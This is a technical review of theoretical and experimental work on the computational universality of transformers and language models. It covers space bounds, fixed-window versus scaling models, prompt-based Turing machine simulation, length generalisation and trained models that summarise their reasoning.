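Nobody has yet improved Williams's bound for multitape machines. *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* (2025), by Nye, would have removed the logarithm, but Nye withdrew it in January 2026 after acknowledging an error. The open-problem catalogue entry *Improve TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[sqrt(t log t)]* (2026) still listed Williams's bound as the record in August. In November 2026, Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* also cited it as the best result for deterministic machines.

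The logarithm comes from the method for *tree evaluation*, the problem of computing the value at the root of a tree from the values below it. If a machine could do this in logarithmic space, Williams's proof would immediately give √t. The best known method comes close, using about log n · log log n space according to *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026).

For other kinds of computation, researchers have found both smaller and larger bounds:

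| Computation of length t | Space needed | For t = one billion |
|---|---|---|
| One-tape Turing machine | about t^(2/5) | 4,000 |
| Multitape Turing machine | √(t log t) | 170,000 |
| Circuit with t gates | √(t log t) | 170,000 |
| Randomised or quantum multitape machine | t/√(log t) | 180 million |

The bound for one-tape machines comes from the *OpenAI Math Collection* and improves on a √t bound from 1968. The bound for circuits comes from Shalunov's *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (2025). Applying Williams's theorem to the best earlier method for circuits would have given a slightly larger bound, √t · (log t)^(3/2).

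Ben Daniel proved the last bound in the table. Randomised machines need so much more space because Williams's method computes the same block many times. If the original machine flipped a coin during that block, every repetition would have to use the same result, and storing all the results could take t cells. Ben Daniel instead counts exactly how many sequences of coin flips lead the machine to accept, using the technique behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A language model that samples its tokens is also randomised, so Williams's bound doesn't automatically apply to it.

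## 2023 to 2026: whether one fixed model can be universal

Each of these constructions lets the context, the number of bits per value, or the network itself grow without limit. A language model in use has a fixed context window, a fixed number format and a fixed number of layers. Some critics therefore argue that the theorems describe a series of larger and larger models, none of which is universal.

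### The objection

Akhlaghpour (2023) originally made a simple version of this argument in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?*. A transformer has a maximum context length, so it has only finitely many possible inputs, and a finite automaton can simulate it. Akhlaghpour withdrew the argument in October 2024 because the maximum isn't part of the transformer's design. Attention works on sequences of any length, and poor performance on long ones results from training.

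The revised essay also accepts numbers of any precision, as long as it is finite. An engineer can always run the same network with more digits, much as one can move a program to a computer with more memory. The complaints that remain are about other things. Of the sixteen papers that Akhlaghpour reviews, five claim Turing completeness incorrectly, eight present universal models that work in critically different ways from transformers, and three make no such claim but are easy to misread. (Some papers fall into more than one group.)

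Cui, Wei and He (2026) return to the objection in *Position*, crediting Akhlaghpour's essay as their inspiration. They distinguish a *fixed system*, in which one model with a constant window and constant precision handles inputs of every length, from a *scaling family*, in which longer inputs get a larger model. All fourteen earlier works they classify as scaling families need a window that grows, and only two keep the precision constant. In their view, such results provide "theoretically meaningful resource bounds but do not establish Turing-completeness".

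They compare the situation to Boolean circuits. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine solves a problem in T(n) steps, then circuits of size about T(n)² solve it too. This requires one circuit for each input length, so the result does not show that a single circuit is universal.

### Reading the context as a tape

A Turing machine needs unlimited space too. Its transition table is finite and fixed, but its tape grows whenever the machine needs another cell. A transformer's weights can be seen as the transition table and its context as the tape. Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder for the power-of-two machine ends with a context of about 22,500 tokens on an input of 1,024 ones and about 49,000 on 2,048 ones, with the same weights. By the stricter standard, a laptop isn't universal either, since its memory is finite.

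This reply answers the comparison with circuits for some constructions but not for others. The circuits in a family may have nothing in common, which is how P/poly comes to include problems that no algorithm can solve. What matters is where the new parts come from when the runs get longer:

| Construction | What changes, besides the context | Where the new values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal; Qiu and colleagues; PENCIL | bits per number | the same weights, with finer rounding |
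| Li and Wang | positional encoding | a formula that uses the window length |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | depth and width | a program that builds a network for a chosen limit |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | width and positional encoding | a circuit for each length, which may be uncomputable |

In the first three rows, an algorithm can supply everything that changes as the input grows, so no outside knowledge enters. The comparison with circuits fits only the last row well.

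On a poster about their paper, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that lengthening the context window usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged. They still count the window as a property of the model, because a model that works with a short window may not work reliably with a longer one. This is a reasonable concern about trained models, whose accuracy tends to fall as the context grows. It doesn't apply to the theorems, which prove that the hand-set weights work at every length. The context-length objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a particular commercial model is universal, but not that universal transformers exist.

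### Growing precision and changing position encodings

The reply is weaker for precision. The part of a Turing machine that carries out each step stays the same size when the tape gets longer, but in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction each step has to handle longer numbers, so the processor grows along with the memory. The growth is slow, and theorists allow similar growth in ordinary computers. The standard model for analysing algorithms assumes that a memory word can hold any address, so words get longer in proportion to log n.

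Akhlaghpour's remedy of adding digits works for a network whose weights were designed to use them. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained with 16-bit numbers to distinguish more positions when it runs with 32-bit numbers.

Li and Wang avoid this problem by keeping the precision constant, but their positional encoding changes with the window. Someone therefore has to choose the window before the run starts, although no algorithm can compute in general how much space a program will need. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) finds that sliding-window transformers remain Turing complete without positional encoding. The window still has to grow, because a model that can read only the last N tokens, and has no other source of information, is a finite automaton.

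### Softmax attention at low precision

Merrill and Sabharwal's decoder uses one layer to find a tape head and another to find the latest write to a cell, but it needs more digits of precision as the context grows. Brösamle and Eckstein's construction grows in depth instead, doing the same jobs in many small steps.

Their decoder numbers positions in binary with r bits, which is enough for contexts of up to 2^r tokens. It writes out the tape heads' positions every r simulated steps. Between these records, it computes the current positions by adding the moves made since the last one, at most r of them, in successive layers. It finds the latest write to a cell by binary search over token positions, which also takes a number of layers proportional to r.

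Every value the network computes along the way is −1, 0 or 1 (with one minor exception), which makes it possible to use softmax. If the best attention score leads the next one by β in a context of n tokens, replacing hard attention with softmax changes the weights by a total of at most

2n · e^(−β)

To keep this below ¼, β must be at least ln(8n), which is about 16 for a million tokens and 23 for a billion. Multiplying both the query and key weights by c multiplies the lead by c². Because the scores start well apart, c only has to grow like (log T)^(3/4), whereas the earlier constructions needed polynomial growth.

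Rounding causes further errors, and a small feed-forward network after each attention layer removes them. It moves any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 back to exactly that number, so errors can't build up from layer to layer. This correction doubles the number of layers. It wouldn't work well in the earlier constructions, where the number of possible values grows with the context and the correcting network would have to grow with it. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

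This decoder also works with sparse attention throughout, unlike Merrill and Sabharwal's. Each attention head needs only one token at a time, because tokens that tie for the highest score carry the same value.

By Cui and colleagues' definition this is still a scaling family, and the tape reply doesn't help, because here the program grows, though slowly. Adding ten position bits makes the longest possible context about a thousand times longer, while the depth increases only in proportion to the number of bits. A single network of this kind can therefore handle every run whose context stays within a very high limit. Jiang and colleagues found a softmax construction that uses the same network at every length, but it is exponentially slower.

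### A model with a fixed window

Cui and colleagues also asked what happens if nothing in the model grows. They describe a fixed system as a triple (T, D, C). T is a transformer that reads at most N tokens. D is the rule for picking the next token, such as always taking the top-scoring one. C is the *context manager*, a program outside the model that stores a string of any length, chooses which part to give the transformer, and updates the string after each new token.

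The question is trivial if C has no limits, because a C that can run Python code makes the system universal whatever the transformer does. Cui and colleagues therefore limit C to a fixed amount of working memory plus strings stored in simple structures such as queues, and allow it only simple operations on the ends of those strings.

Their first manager lets the model read and write until the window is almost full, then replaces the text in the window with the model's summary of it and continues with the next part of the input. Such a system can recognise only regular languages, because everything it retains about the input has to fit in the window. A window of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^5,000 possible contents. There are more 17,000-bit strings than that, so at least two of them must leave the same text in the window. Suppose the task is to check whether the second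 half of the input repeats the first. If the second half is one of those two strings, the system gives the same answer whichever of them came first, so it gets one case wrong. For the same reason, it can't recognise palindromes or check binary addition on inputs of every length. Letting the manager move back and forth over the input wouldn't help, since finite automata that can reread their input still recognise only regular languages.

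This result is consistent with the theorems on PENCIL and summarised chain of thought, in which a model that writes summaries can simulate any Turing machine. In those theorems, the summaries may grow in proportion to S, the space the machine uses, whereas Cui and colleagues hold the summary's length constant. A Turing machine with constant S also recognises only regular languages. In both settings, a summarising model has about as much memory as its context can hold.

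How severe the limit is depends on the constant. PENCIL's schedule needs about three tokens per cell, so a window of a million tokens can hold a machine with about 330,000 cells, ignoring special tokens. A binary counter of that size could run for longer than any physical computer will. For a real model, the restriction matters mainly when the window can't hold the input or the information the model has to keep from it.

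### A queue outside the window

Their second manager keeps the whole text in a queue. The model reads the first N tokens, then the manager appends the model's output to the end of the queue and removes the first token. In Li and Wang's construction the whole queue is inside the window, but here most of it is outside, and the model reads each part when it reaches the front.

Since each step removes one token and adds one, the queue stays the same length as the input. A Turing machine can simulate the system by storing those n tokens, so linear space is an upper limit. Cui and colleagues proved that the system reaches this limit, even with a window of two tokens.

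The first comes from *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024), which shows that rules that look at two symbols are enough to simulate any machine with linear space. Each symbol in the queue stands for one cell of the tape, and one symbol also carries a mark that records the machine's state and the position of the tape head. When an unmarked symbol is followed by the marked one, a rule can put the unmarked symbol back with the mark on it, which moves the head one cell to the left. Moving right is much harder, because a rule can use only a symbol and the one behind it, so information travels only to the left. The construction therefore sends a slow mark and a fast mark leftwards around the queue until one reaches the right-hand neighbour. In a queue of n symbols, a move to the left takes 2n steps and a move to the right takes n(n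 − 1)² + 3n, which for 100 symbols gives 200 and 980,400 steps.

Second, a one-layer transformer can apply any table of such rules with ordinary softmax attention and constant precision. It has no positional encoding, so it needs another way to tell the first token from the second. One attention head gives more weight to tokens that differ from the current one, and another gives more weight to tokens that match it. The heads mix the two tokens in different known proportions, so the network can recover both by solving two linear equations. A feed-forward network then looks up the output, with one unit for each possible pair.

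If the model may produce two tokens in a step, the queue can grow, and Schuurmans and colleagues proved that the system can then simulate any Turing machine. Cui and colleagues sketch how to do this with a model that produces one token at a time. The manager calls the model twice on the same pair, with a different control token in front each time, before removing the first token of the queue.

| Context manager | What the whole system can compute |
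|---|---|
| summarises when the window is full | at most what a machine with constant space can |
| queue, one new token per step | exactly what a machine with linear space can |
| queue, up to two new tokens per step | anything computable |
| memory that the system can read and write | anything computable |
| runs arbitrary programs | anything computable, with any model |

### Existing language models as processors

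These proofs choose the transformer's weights to suit the task. Two experiments instead controlled existing language models through prompts alone. In both, the model had to act as the transition table of U15,2, a small universal Turing machine with 15 states and two tape symbols that Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published in 2009.

*Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) reported the first experiment, which used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A short Python program stored the tape, the position of the tape head and a prompt for each of the 15 states. At each step, the program inserted the symbol under the head into the prompt for the current state and sent that prompt to the model. The model replied with the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The program extracted these with regular expressions,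 a simple way to match patterns in text, and updated the memory.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans ran the model on each of them, always taking the most likely token, and every reply was correct. Since no other case can occur, and the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the system will run the universal machine correctly for any number of steps.

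The behaviour was brittle. Some other models failed, and the prompts had to be very compact. Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow "if, then, else" instructions, so Schuurmans used only "if, then". That ruled out a smaller universal machine with six states and four symbols, which needs three conditions per state.

Schuurmans and colleagues later judged that the external program weakened this result because it did part of the computing. In 2024 they replaced the memory and the regular expressions with a queue. Translating U15,2 into rules of the kind described above gave 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. The tape can grow only through the 16 rules that produce two symbols.

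This time the model was Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001. A system prompt contained copies of the entire rule set, and each request also included the two symbols at the front of the queue. Schuurmans and colleagues set the temperature to zero and fixed the random seeds to make the output deterministic, then tested all 2,027 rules one by one. After some experimentation, they found a prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly.

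### How much the surrounding loop does

Schuurmans and colleagues describe their result as universal computation "without external intervention". The program around the model does less than in 2023, but it still stores the queue, resends the system prompt with every request, moves the two-symbol window forward, and adds each reply to the end of the queue. In ordinary decoding, a new token directly follows the text the model has just processed, whereas here thousands of symbols may separate them.

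All of these systems keep their memory outside the weights, but they retrieve it differently. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, attention searches the whole record, so the window has to grow with the record. In the 2023 experiment, the Python program looks up the numbered cell directly. In the queue, the program rotates the symbols until the right one reaches the front. A fixed window therefore either moves the search from the model to the loop or replaces it with many extra steps. For the Gemini system, moving the tape head one cell to the right on a tape of about 100 cells would take nearly a million requests.

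In both experiments, the prompt already contains the answers. Flan-U-PaLM had to choose between two lines of text, and Gemini had to find the matching rule in a list. A lookup table with 29 or 2,027 rows, respectively, could have done the same job. Schuurmans and colleagues point out that even a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it without a neural network, can simulate any Turing machine with this kind of decoding. A system with unlimited storage outside the model can therefore be universal even if the model is very simple, so universality is little evidence of the model's own ability. The experiments do show that trained models with unchanged weights can follow a fixed set of rules exactly, at least when each request is short and contains every rule they need.

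## 2025 and 2026: whether training can produce such simulations

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little to reduce the error on examples, so it may never reach the weights set by hand in the universality proofs. For example, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that small transformers computing parity in a single pass failed to fit even their training data, although weights that compute parity exist. Training can also fit the examples and still produce the wrong algorithm, because many different rules agree with a Turing machine on every run of up to 50 steps, and most of them go wrong on longer runs.

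### Learning from complete traces

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved that even a model much simpler than a transformer can learn any efficiently computable function if its training examples contain every intermediate step. The model is linear. To produce a token, it adds up the earlier bits with certain weights and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold. One such rule can't compute whether exactly one of two bits x₁ and x₂ is 1, but two in succession can:

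a = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2

answer = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2a ≥ 1

A longer chain can evaluate a circuit with one token per gate, and a circuit of size polynomial in T can simulate a Turing machine that runs for T steps. Learning is easy because the training text gives the correct inputs and output for every token, so each token is a separate linear problem that known methods solve efficiently. If the model gets each of n tokens wrong with probability at most ε/n, the chain contains an error with probability at most ε. For 99% accuracy over 1,000 tokens, an error rate of 0.001% per token is enough.

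The difficult part is then obtaining the training data, because each example must contain the full trace of a computation that solves the problem. Shorter traces make learning harder. For example, a model whose rules combine up to k bits needs only about n/k tokens to compute the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, but the work needed to learn those rules by gradient descent grows exponentially with k.

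Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, found a similar advantage for transformers. Their bound on the error for parity grows linearly with the number of bits if the model writes a chain of thought, and exponentially if it doesn't. The bound assumes that training finds weights no larger, and no more sensitive to small changes, than those in a hand-built network.

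Malach's theorem fixes the input length, and the model has separate weights for every position. In Malach's main arithmetic experiment, a network without attention trained on three quarters of all pairs of four-digit numbers. It correctly multiplied 96.9% of the held-out pairs it was tested on, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, but the experiment didn't include longer numbers. A learned Turing machine simulation is of little use unless it also works on runs longer than those in training, an ability called *length generalisation*.

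### C-RASP and the idealised learner

The main theory of length generalisation uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program can check which token is at a position, count the earlier positions that meet a condition, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine conditions with "and" and "not". Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added limited information about positions, such as whether one token directly precedes another. This program checks whether a string contains "ab":

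1. Mark each position that holds b and directly follows an a.
2. Count the marked positions.
3. Accept if the count is at least 1.

A transformer can compare such counts by averaging over all earlier positions, since the resulting fractions have the same denominator.

C-RASP can express majority and balanced brackets of one kind, but not parity, the copying of arbitrary strings, or the addition of n-digit numbers. It also can't determine whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is a b. If e stands for "nothing written", this is the problem of finding the latest write to a cell.

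Huang and colleagues connected C-RASP to learning through an idealised learner. For each context length n, it picks nearly the simplest transformer that gives the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. A simple transformer here has few layers and heads, low precision, small weights, and little attention that depends only on the positions of distant tokens. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for every n above some threshold, the chosen transformer is also right on inputs of up to n tokens.

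The proof works by elimination. Because the program exists, the simplest solution is below a fixed level of complexity, and only finitely many algorithms are below that level. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input, and the learner rejects it once the training inputs are long enough to include that one. Eventually only correct algorithms are left.

Experiments mostly support the predictions. Huang and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 regular languages and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models succeeded on the 13 languages that have C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

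But Altabaa and colleagues found an exception that matters for Turing machines. In their *k-hop induction* task, the model repeatedly looks up an earlier occurrence of a token and moves to the token after it. C-RASP predicts that this is hard, yet small transformers learned it and handled longer inputs. C-RASP has no attention that depends on the content of tokens, so it may underestimate how well transformers do on lookup tasks.

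### Simulating a counter machine

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended C-RASP to chains of thought. A program in the extended language has a condition for each possible token, and the next token is the one whose condition holds at the end of the text so far.

They simulated a *counter machine* instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a finite set of states and a few counters that hold whole numbers. In one step, it can change its counters by constant amounts and check whether a counter is zero. Such machines can compute anything a Turing machine can. The decoder writes one token for each step, naming the transition that the machine takes. A counter's value is its starting value plus the effects of all transitions so far, so the decoder needs to know only how often each transition has occurred and never has to search for the latest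 write. Softmax attention is enough for this because it computes an exact average when all scores are equal.

To check whether a string has an even number of a's, the machine starts with that number and subtracts 2 while the result is positive. With four a's, the decoder writes "subtract" twice, reaches 0 and accepts. With five, it writes "subtract" three times, reaches −1 and stops without accepting.

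This works without positional encodings for any computable problem in which the order of the input symbols doesn't matter. It fails on palindromes because a string has exponentially many possible first halves but only polynomially many possible combinations of counts over them. Two different halves must therefore produce the same counts, and the chain of thought can't distinguish them later.

To overcome this, Jiang and colleagues added a relative positional encoding that is the same for every machine. It lets a token at position j pick out the positions marked by 1s in the binary digits of j after the first 0. The decoder appends filler tokens until the length of the text marks exactly the positions of the a's, and then continues until it marks those of the b's. For the input abb, suitable lengths are 20 and 51. In binary, 20 is 10100, and the digits after the first 0 are 100, which mark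 the a in the first position. Likewise, 51 is 110011, and the digits after the first 0 are 011, which mark the b's in the second and third. The counter machine then starts with the numbers 20 and 51, which together encode the whole input.

The filler makes the construction exponentially slow. An input of m symbols requires a text of at least 2^(m+1) tokens, or more than two million for 20 symbols. The counter machine slows it further. It must store the tape as a number, as Siegelmann and Sontag's network did, but it can change that number only by constants. Moving the tape head requires doubling or halving the number, so each move takes on the order of 2^S steps for S binary cells. Jiang and colleagues left analyzing the running time to future work.

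### What a fixed vocabulary rules out

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues studied transformers with more standard positional encodings. They proved that if the vocabulary is finite, any decision problem with a chain of thought in C-RASP is in TC0, however long the chain is.

The proof also relies on the small number of possible counts. Everything the chain can use from the input fits into a fixed number of counts, which take about log n bits. A TC0 circuit can compute these counts and replace the entire chain of thought with a table that lists the final answer for each combination.

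This table doesn't have to be computable, so the theorem is about non-uniform TC0. It therefore doesn't contradict Jiang and colleagues' result for inputs made of a single repeated symbol. Such inputs have only one answer per length, which can be built into the circuit for that length.

For problems outside this class, the idealised learner must fail at infinitely many training lengths if the test inputs are long enough relative to the training length. Tracking five objects through a series of swaps is such a problem, unless non-uniform TC0 contains NC1. A decoder with hand-set weights can solve it with linearly many tokens, but the theory predicts that training won't produce a solution that works at every length.

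### Signposts and recorded changes

Kraus and colleagues identified two obstacles in the usual Turing machine simulation. The first is finding one particular earlier position, which the decoder has to do to return to a cell or copy a string. C-RASP can't single out a distant position by its number. The second is finding the latest of several writes to the same cell.

They solve the first problem by giving every cell its own token, called a *signpost*. The input 10 becomes 1 c₁ 0 c₂, and the decoder finds earlier entries about a cell by looking for the same signpost. Longer tapes need more signposts, so the vocabulary has to grow. The programs use an extended language, C*-RASP, which can check whether two signposts match without treating each one as a separate case.

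For the second, the decoder records changes instead of values. If a record contains one write of 0 and one write of 1, counting can't reveal which came last. If it contains the changes "1 to 0" and "0 to 1", and the cell started with 1, then the cell must hold 1 again. In general, the decoder calculates a balance for each symbol s:

balance of s = (1 if the cell started with s, otherwise 0) + changes to s − changes from s

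The symbol now in the cell has a balance of 1, and all others have a balance of 0.

The following machine counts upwards in binary, with the lowest digit first and a # at the left end of the tape. The input is #10, which stands for 1, so the digits are in cells c₂ and c₃. For each step, the decoder writes the state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change:

| Step | State | Signpost | Balance of 0 | Balance of 1 | Change recorded |
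|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | back | c₁ | 0 | 0 | none (the cell holds #) |
| 2 | carry | c₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 to 0 |
| 3 | carry | c₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | back | c₂ | 1 | 0 | none |
| 5 | back | c₁ | 0 | 0 | none (the cell holds #) |
| 6 | carry | c₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

Cell c₂ started with 1 and, by step 6, has changed from 1 to 0 once. The balance of 1 is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 and the balance of 0 is 0 + 1 = 1, so the decoder reads a 0. After this step the digits are 11, which stands for 3.

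Each step of a one-tape machine takes four tokens, so the chain, and with it the context, grows in proportion to the running time T. For the power-of-two machine on 1,024 ones, the simulation alone takes 86,020 tokens. The decoder can't simply drop old changes from the context, because each one counts towards a balance.

The idealised learner can learn this simulation because the same rule applies to every signpost. Training examples begin at a random signpost, so high-numbered signposts appear even in short examples. Kraus and colleagues point out that a model with a window of N tokens needs only N/2 signposts. A window of a million tokens still requires half a million extra vocabulary entries.

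The results of the two papers depend on these assumptions:

| Result | Positional encoding | Vocabulary | What chains of thought can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, order of input irrelevant | none | fixed | anything computable |
| Jiang and colleagues, any input | special relative encoding | fixed | anything computable, but exponentially slowly |
| Kraus and colleagues, negative result | none or learned absolute encodings | fixed | only problems in non-uniform TC0 |
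| Kraus and colleagues, positive result | learned absolute encodings | grows with the problem | anything computable, in time proportional to T |

Kraus and colleagues expect the negative result to also hold for rotary encodings and ALiBi, two common methods that build relative distance into attention. The result does not apply to Jiang and colleagues' relative encoding, because that encoding can pick out arbitrary sets of distant positions. According to Kraus and colleagues, nobody has yet used it to train a language model.

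### Training experiments

Jiang and colleagues trained small transformers to write the traces of counter machines for five arithmetic problems, such as checking whether a number is prime or whether one number is the product of two others. The training inputs had up to 100 symbols. An answer counted as correct only if the whole trace was right. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Problem | Unary, 201–300 symbols | Binary with special encoding, 201–300 | Binary without it, 1–100 | Binary without it, 101–200 |
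|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 100 | 100 | 95.0 | 0.40 |
| Powers of two | 99.96 | 100 | 82.8 | 0.06 |
| Division | 99.99 | 100 | 76.4 | 0.02 |
| Greatest common divisor | 99.70 | 100 | 70.2 | 0.03 |
| Multiplication | 99.98 | 100 | 64.4 | 0.02 |

The difference in results came from the special encoding, even though the models without it were larger. But the experiment can't have followed the general construction in full, since an input of 100 binary digits would need more than 10³⁰ filler tokens. The unary results are also less impressive than they look, because the test strings were random and, for the problems with two or three numbers, most weren't in the required format of all a's, then all b's, then all c's.

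Kraus and colleagues trained models with 25 million parameters and absolute positional encodings on three tasks, with training lengths of up to 30 and test lengths of up to 60:

| Task | Ordinary chain of thought | Improved format |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | fails on longer inputs | recording only changes works up to twice the training length |
| Evaluating Boolean formulas | weak on longer inputs | signposts improve accuracy markedly |
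| Tracking five objects through swaps | weak on longer inputs | signposts work up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improves accuracy further |

For parity, the ordinary chain gives the running result after every bit, so the decoder has to find the next bit by its position. The improved chain gives a new result only for each 1, alternating between "even" and "odd" until there is one more result than there are 1s, so the decoder only has to count.

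A simpler version of the swapping task, with two kinds of object, helped show what each remedy does. Signposts greatly reduced copying errors, but wrong updates became the main problem on longer inputs. When recorded changes were added to the signposts, wrong updates stayed rare.

For each task and format, Kraus and colleagues tried seven random seeds and three training configurations. These results come from the best three seeds, which they chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs. The swapping task was also hard to train. When they raised the training length to 50, only one run with both remedies generalised.

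Signposts also helped existing language models. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B five worked examples each, with ordinary numbers as signposts. Accuracy on Boolean formulas and swaps generally improved, especially on longer problems. In a separate test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the program recorded each variable's old and new value.

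### What the idealised learner leaves out

The idealised learner is given every input up to a certain length and fits all of them perfectly. There are more than 10¹⁵ bit strings of up to 50 symbols, so a real training set can contain only a tiny fraction of them. By definition, the learner also finds a solution close to the simplest, whereas gradient descent may not. Kraus and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that gradient descent can learn to track rearrangements at greater lengths, but the proof covers only that task and also requires a growing vocabulary.

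The guarantee also does not specify a sufficient training length. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calculated sufficient lengths for a restricted two-layer version of C-RASP. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size of the program for full C-RASP.

This can make the theory's predictions misleading. Parity has no C-RASP program, but parity restricted to strings with at most k a's has one for every k. The theory predicts length generalisation for the restricted version, but trained models fail even at k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the failure to the amount of data needed. Their bound on the number of training strings is exponential in k for restricted parity, but only polynomial for checking whether a string has more than k a's. The bounds apply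 to restricted versions of C-RASP with a fixed alphabet, so they don't cover the signpost simulation.

The transformers in the theory also differ slightly from standard ones. They multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, and their feed-forward networks may use a function that jumps from 0 to 1.

All of these guarantees depend on training data that contains correct traces in a suitable format. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that recorded changes can be hard to define for real-world problems, where it isn't obvious what the Turing machine would be. Reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning, in which they write their own chains and are rewarded for correct answers. The guarantees don't establish whether such training would lead a model to a format that works at every length.

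## 2025 and 2026: trained models that summarise, erase or divide their reasoning

A decoder can simulate a Turing machine in a context proportional to the machine's memory if it writes down whatever it still needs and then deletes old text at the right moments. Trained models have to learn when to delete text and what to keep. Researchers have taught these skills on puzzles, where an ordinary program can generate perfect examples, and on competition mathematics, where nobody knows in advance what a good summary should contain.

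### Search puzzles

Yang and colleagues tested PENCIL on Boolean formulas, with and without "for all" and "there exists", and on Einstein's puzzle, where clues determine who lives in which house with which pet. They ran a search algorithm on each problem and recorded its steps, placing PENCIL's special tokens around every branch. They split this record into training examples, each containing only the text still in the context at that point. The models learned to predict only the tokens written since the last deletion.

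For comparison, models of the same size learned from the same records without deleting anything. All of them had a window of 2,048 tokens. The models for formulas had 10.6 million parameters, and those for Einstein's puzzle had 25.2 million. These are the results on the largest problems:

| Problem | Longest context, nothing erased | Longest context with erasing | Accuracy, nothing erased | Accuracy with erasing |
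|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas with 10 variables | 13,804 | 2,507 | 50% | 100% |
| Formulas with "for all" and "there exists", 10 variables | 151,661 | 649 | 73% | 100% |
| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses and 5 attributes | 151,192 | 3,335 | 25% | 97% |

Guessing would be right half the time on the formulas and one time in five on Einstein's puzzle. A record of 150,000 tokens can't fit into a window of 2,048, and Yang and colleagues cut off whatever didn't fit, so the large differences mainly reflect that limit. When they removed the limit in a separate test on formulas with three to six variables, the models that erased text still learned faster for the same amount of computation.

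The erasing models didn't always follow the algorithm exactly. On the largest version of Einstein's puzzle, 78% of their reasoning steps matched the correct record. Some contexts were longer than the window even after erasing, which may explain some of the mismatches.

Yang, Srebro and Li compared three methods for determining whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. The training records showed an exact solver working through possible moves and the positions they lead to. One model kept the whole record, one used PENCIL, and a third, recursive model opened a new context for each position and returned only "win" or "lose". All three had 3.2 million parameters and the same amount of training.

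| | Whole record kept | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |
| Entire search correct | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Entire search correct, searches longer than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Right answer with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |

All three models gave the right final answer at least 96% of the time, but the answer is one of only two words and a model can reach it through an invalid search, so the stricter measures are more informative. PENCIL's context was less than a twentieth as long as the full record, but its searches were no more accurate at familiar lengths, so shortening the context wasn't enough by itself to improve accuracy there. The recursive model may have done better because its context contained only the current position and the results it needed.

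### Sudoku and the size of the working state

Sudoku allows a cleaner test of long reasoning, because a hard puzzle can take a thousand times as many steps as an easy one on a grid of the same size. Brösamle and Eckstein trained transformers to imitate a program that fills in digits by trial and error and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Some models kept the full record of their reasoning, while others wrote a summary of the program's state after every 512 tokens and continued from that summary alone.

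Models with summaries needed only six layers to get close to the best accuracy at the vector size used. Models of the same size without summaries learned short searches but not long ones. When the training puzzles required up to 16,384 tokens, these models did badly even on puzzles that required far fewer, and longer training only partly helped.

To handle a longer context, Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction needs a larger network, while Merrill and Sabharwal's needs more precise numbers. In the experiment, increasing the depth from six layers to eight solved the problem, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This suggests that network size was the limit, but the evidence is weak because deeper networks tend to do better for many reasons and the experiment covers only one task.

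A larger, 12-layer model that summarises its reasoning was trained only on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which take between one and nine million tokens each, roughly 240 to 2,200 times the longest search in training. If any wrong token would have ruined a solution, the model can't have made more than about one error in 12 million tokens.

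This is possible because the grid always has 81 cells. To continue a search, the program needs a record of which digits it has filled in, which of them are guesses, and which alternatives it has yet to try. A harder puzzle makes the program change this record more often, but the record doesn't get longer. Every segment of a nine-million-token search therefore looks much like the segments in training, and the model never has to handle a longer text than it did then.

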